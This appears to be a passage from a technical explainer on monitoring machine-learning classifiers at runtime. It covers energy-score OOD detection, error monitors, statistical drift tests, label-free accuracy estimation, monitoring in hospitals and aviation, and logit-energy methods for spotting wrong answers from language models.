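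The gap would be much wider in a system where OOD inputs are rare. If the classifier in the running example mislabels 5.2% of familiar inputs, as the CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 experiment did, it makes about 515 errors a day on them and another 100 on inputs from new classes. A perfect OOD detector would catch only those 100, which are 16% of all errors.

However, some of the 495 false alarms would be for familiar inputs that the classifier got wrong. If a third of them were, 232 of the 562 alarms, or 41%, would be for inputs the classifier got wrong. An engineer can measure the share of false alarms that are for misclassified inputs on labelled familiar data, without collecting any OOD inputs.

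The energy score can rate an image that could equally be a cat or a dog as more familiar than an unfamiliar object. That ranking is right for OOD detection, but an error monitor should flag both images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including the energy score, and found that they ranked differently for OOD detection than for error detection. ReAct's clipping, for instance, helped more clearly with error detection than with OOD detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitoring thresholds, also evaluates monitors by the errors they catch.

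Guérin and colleagues also found an easy improvement. A monitor fitted to all of the training data treats every training image as an example of a safe input, including the 127 out of 50,000 that their ResNet-34 mislabelled. Leaving such images out raised one monitor's average recall, the share of errors it caught, from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of its alarms that were right stayed at about 0.68. They suggest also leaving out mislabelled inputs when choosing thresholds for other monitors. For the energy score, this would mean using only familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

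A driving system has to find objects as well as classify them, and *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all. In that case, a monitor that scores each detected object from its logits would produce no score for an overlooked pedestrian.

### Noticing that a stream has changed

Changes that are invisible in a single input can be obvious in a large batch. Suppose a new scanner lowers the energy score of every image by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the monitor now flags 6.1% of familiar images instead of 5%, and the cause can't be identified from any single alarm. But the average of $n$ independent scores varies by only $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, so the shift is as large as this random variation for 100 images and ten times as large for 10,000.

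Counting alarms also works. If the share of OOD inputs in the running example rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of alarms rises from 562 to 686. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 23, so the change stands out, even though most of the alarms are still false.

Both calculations assume that inputs are independent. Consecutive video frames are not, and a hospital's patients may differ between weekdays and weekends. A threshold based only on sampling noise would then raise too many alarms.

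A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number computed from each input, such as one of the classifier's outputs. It compares the share of old values below a threshold with the share of new values below it. If 20% of last month's values and 50% of today's are below 0.8, for example, the gap at 0.8 is 0.3. The test finds the largest gap across all thresholds, then calculates how likely a largest gap of at least that size would be if nothing had changed.

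Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, applied this test to each of a classifier's softmax outputs. Ten classes require ten tests, so they raised an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 0.005, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. They simulated many shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes and removing images from one class. The table shows the share of shifts detected, overall and by the proportion of new data affected.

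| New images tested | All shifts | 10% of data affected | 100% of data affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Overall, this method detected changes in the stream better than tests on the raw pixels, tests on compressed versions of the images, or a new classifier trained to tell old images from new ones. It used only the posterior, so it made no use of the implicit density.

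A change in one part of a system can go unnoticed when an engineer pools all the data. If one of ten equally busy hospitals buys a new scanner, only 10% of the pooled images change, which is the hardest case in the table. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes monitoring each hospital separately and combining the signals, and tests this in a simulation with real breast-imaging data.

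A detected change may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of objects by viewing angle, using one half of the rotation as old data and the other half as new. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test even detected a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

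To find out whether a shift matters, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. People then label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new and check how accurate the original classifier is on them. This required only one label for every 100 to 1,000 inputs. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, a daily test could trigger this labeling up to 18 times a year when nothing had changed.

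An attacker can also craft inputs that a monitor scores as in-distribution, and Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their tests as a defence against this.

### Estimating accuracy from a batch of energies

An engineer usually wants to know how much accuracy has fallen, not just that the inputs have changed. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, estimate this from the energies of an unlabelled batch. For $N$ inputs, their measure is

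$$\text{MDE}=\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{E(x_i)}-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x_i)$$

where $E(x_i)$ is the energy of input $i$, or minus its energy score. MDE stands for "meta-distribution energy". The method has four steps:

1. Make many altered versions of a labelled test set, for example by adding fog or noise at different strengths.
2. Compute the classifier's accuracy and the MDE on each version.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from the MDE.
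4. Compute the MDE of a new, unlabelled batch and read its estimated accuracy from the line.

If three inputs all have an energy of −11, the MDE is $\log 3$, or 1.10. If one of them has an energy of −7 instead, the MDE rises to 2.70. Adding the same number to every energy in the batch changes both terms of the formula equally, so the MDE stays the same. The MDE therefore measures how uneven the energies are, and it can't detect a change that lowers every input's score by exactly the same amount. It also grows with $N$, so batches should be the same size.

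Peng and colleagues tested the method on datasets that differ naturally from the training data but have the same classes. MNLI, or Multi-NLI, is the sentence-entailment task. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate in percentage points.

| Training data | Average largest softmax | Average energy | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
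| MNLI | 16.1 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, and even the plain average of the energies does much better than the average confidence. The errors were larger on the hardest sets, at 4.8 points for one of the CIFAR-10 shifts and 8.4 for one of the language sets. Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the MDE to the classifier's loss, but it assumes a temperature close to zero, and in their experiments the measure worked best at a temperature of 1. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

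The method assumes that no new classes appear, and it becomes much less accurate when some classes are far more common than others. It also can't replace a monitor for individual inputs. In the running example, the 100 OOD inputs reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is smaller than the typical error of the estimate. The method is better suited to detecting a broad decline in accuracy, such as one caused by a season of fog.

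### What hospitals monitor

Reports from hospitals suggest that much simpler checks find many of the problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these algorithms outline organs or process images rather than classify them.

The team tracks how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails, and what users report. It also applies Kolmogorov–Smirnov and other statistical tests to patient demographics and scanner settings. An alert goes out when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range. This alert can identify a new scanner directly, while a test on the classifier's outputs would need enough images to detect the scanner's effects.

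Weekly runs fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the computer infrastructure cut off a prostate algorithm. A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output, and when it failed, the median time to finish a case was 44 minutes instead of 19. An energy score could not have detected these problems, because an algorithm that doesn't run, or crashes, has no output to score.

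*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a real shift at Clalit Health Services, which uses a model to predict patients' risk of hospitalisation. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs detected a change in the results of a blood test, caused by a new laboratory test kit introduced that March. The case study notes that a change in a more important input could have affected the model's predictions, so this shift seems to have been mostly harmless. Monitoring each input separately also made the cause easier to find, because the alert showed which input had changed, and a fall in an overall density would not have shown this.

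Such monitoring is not yet the norm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on user feedback, audits and reports of harm. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses borrowing a tool from manufacturing, the control chart, which raises an alert when a measurement leaves its normal range. Mayo's team already uses control charts.

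Labels remain the most direct check on accuracy. If an AI system reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, the usual opportunity to notice errors would be lost. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the images that the AI calls normal. If they read 300 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. This check doesn't depend on any assumption about density, but the readings take time to collect and can't stop an individual error as it happens.

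### Driving, aviation and safety cases

A vehicle or aircraft has to respond to both sudden and gradual changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of lights failing around a warehouse robot and plants growing around a farm robot. The lighting failure needs an alarm within moments, while the plant growth needs a comparison over weeks.

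*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors for automated vehicles. One checks whether the camera and the laser scanner give the same picture of the surroundings. The other detects scenes unlike those in the training data and records them for engineers to use in retraining the system. In a demonstration, a road user of a known class behaved in an unfamiliar way. After retraining, the monitor treated the same behaviour as known. Recording scenes for retraining is a sensible use for an unreliable alarm, because a false alarm takes up only some storage and an engineer's time. It improves later versions of the system but doesn't protect the vehicle when it first encounters an unfamiliar scene.

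OOD detection alone does not satisfy aviation guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a component should work, such as particular regions, weather or times of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of input: those outside this domain, those within it but missing from the training data, and those on which the model fails.

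Dario and colleagues consider a system that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. If the system isn't designed for thick fog, a visibility sensor could raise the alarm without examining the network. Detecting an unusual runway in clear weather might require an OOD detector, and catching the network's failure to find an ordinary runway would require an error monitor. They note that the limits of the operating domain don't always match the limits of the data, so passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others.

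*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance on runtime monitoring names the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation as the three targets. An energy score monitors the output. The paper argues that methods for monitoring the internal representation are missing, and proposes rejecting an image when the network's representation lacks the features on which its estimate normally relies. This could happen even when the image looks ordinary and the network's answer is confident.

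An engineer also has to justify a monitor's performance in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that familiar data are enough to measure a detector's false-alarm rate. The share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch is harder to measure, because nobody has a representative sample of them. In the running example, the prediction of 495 false alarms is therefore fairly reliable, but the prediction of 67 catches holds only if the OOD inputs in use resemble those in the benchmark.

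Distribution shift is easier to handle when its cause is specific and known. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, half of the situations outside a driving component's intended scope arise because the vehicle has left Germany, and a location check detects this 99% of the time. The check therefore catches at least 49.5% of all such situations. An engineer can use traffic data and expert judgement to defend that figure, but not to defend a general claim that an energy score detects unfamiliar inputs.

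The fourth premise is therefore not always true. Flagging OOD inputs makes a system safer only if the classifier would have mislabelled enough of them and the response to an alarm prevents more harm than the false alarms cause.

### Logit energies in language models

A language model's classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Because of the common offset, the log-sum-exp of its logits isn't the log density of the prompt. The model already defines the probability of a text explicitly, so an implicit density is also unnecessary. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

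*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logit energies to detect wrong answers rather than distribution shift. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and scores each group by the logits of the tokens the model chose, not by the log-sum-exp. It improves on semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning and so fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

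In tests of two models on Chinese and English question-answering sets, semantic energy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. When all the sampled answers agreed, semantic entropy was no better than chance, while semantic energy scored 0.59 to 0.67. But over all questions, a semantic energy threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers would also accept 64% to 75% of the wrong ones (the FPR95).

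Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, because cross-entropy does not fully determine them. It leaves their common offset free, since adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss. The paper describes this as a freedom of scale, but multiplying the logits by a constant does change the loss.

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare two numbers from consecutive steps. The first is the logit of a token when the model chooses it. The second is the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next step, when that token has become part of the text. If the logits formed a single consistent energy model of the whole text, the two would be equal. The difference is the "spilled energy":

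$$\Delta E=f_{x_i}(x_{<i})-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x_{\le i})}$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $x_i$, and $x_{\le i}$ also includes that token.

Adding a suitable offset to the logits at each step would make every difference zero without changing any next-token probability, so a nonzero difference doesn't mean that the model's probabilities are inconsistent. With that offset, the log-sum-exp would equal the log probability of the text so far, plus a constant. Ordinary training doesn't select that offset, so any link between spilled energy and errors has to be established by experiment.

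The experiments show a link, but it is uneven. Across nine benchmarks, spilled energy had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.77 for four versions of the Llama 3 and Mistral models, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for the chosen token's logit alone. On Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, it was close to chance for all four. It also gives false alarms on punctuation and at the start of sentences, where many next tokens are plausible, so good results depend on first locating the exact words that contain the answer.

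Minut and colleagues also tested the log-sum-exp on its own. For one Llama model, the lowest energy among the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.98 on one benchmark and 0.14 on another. An AUROC of 0.14 means the score ranked answers mostly backwards, so an engineer would need labelled answers from each new task to know whether high or low values should trigger the alarm.
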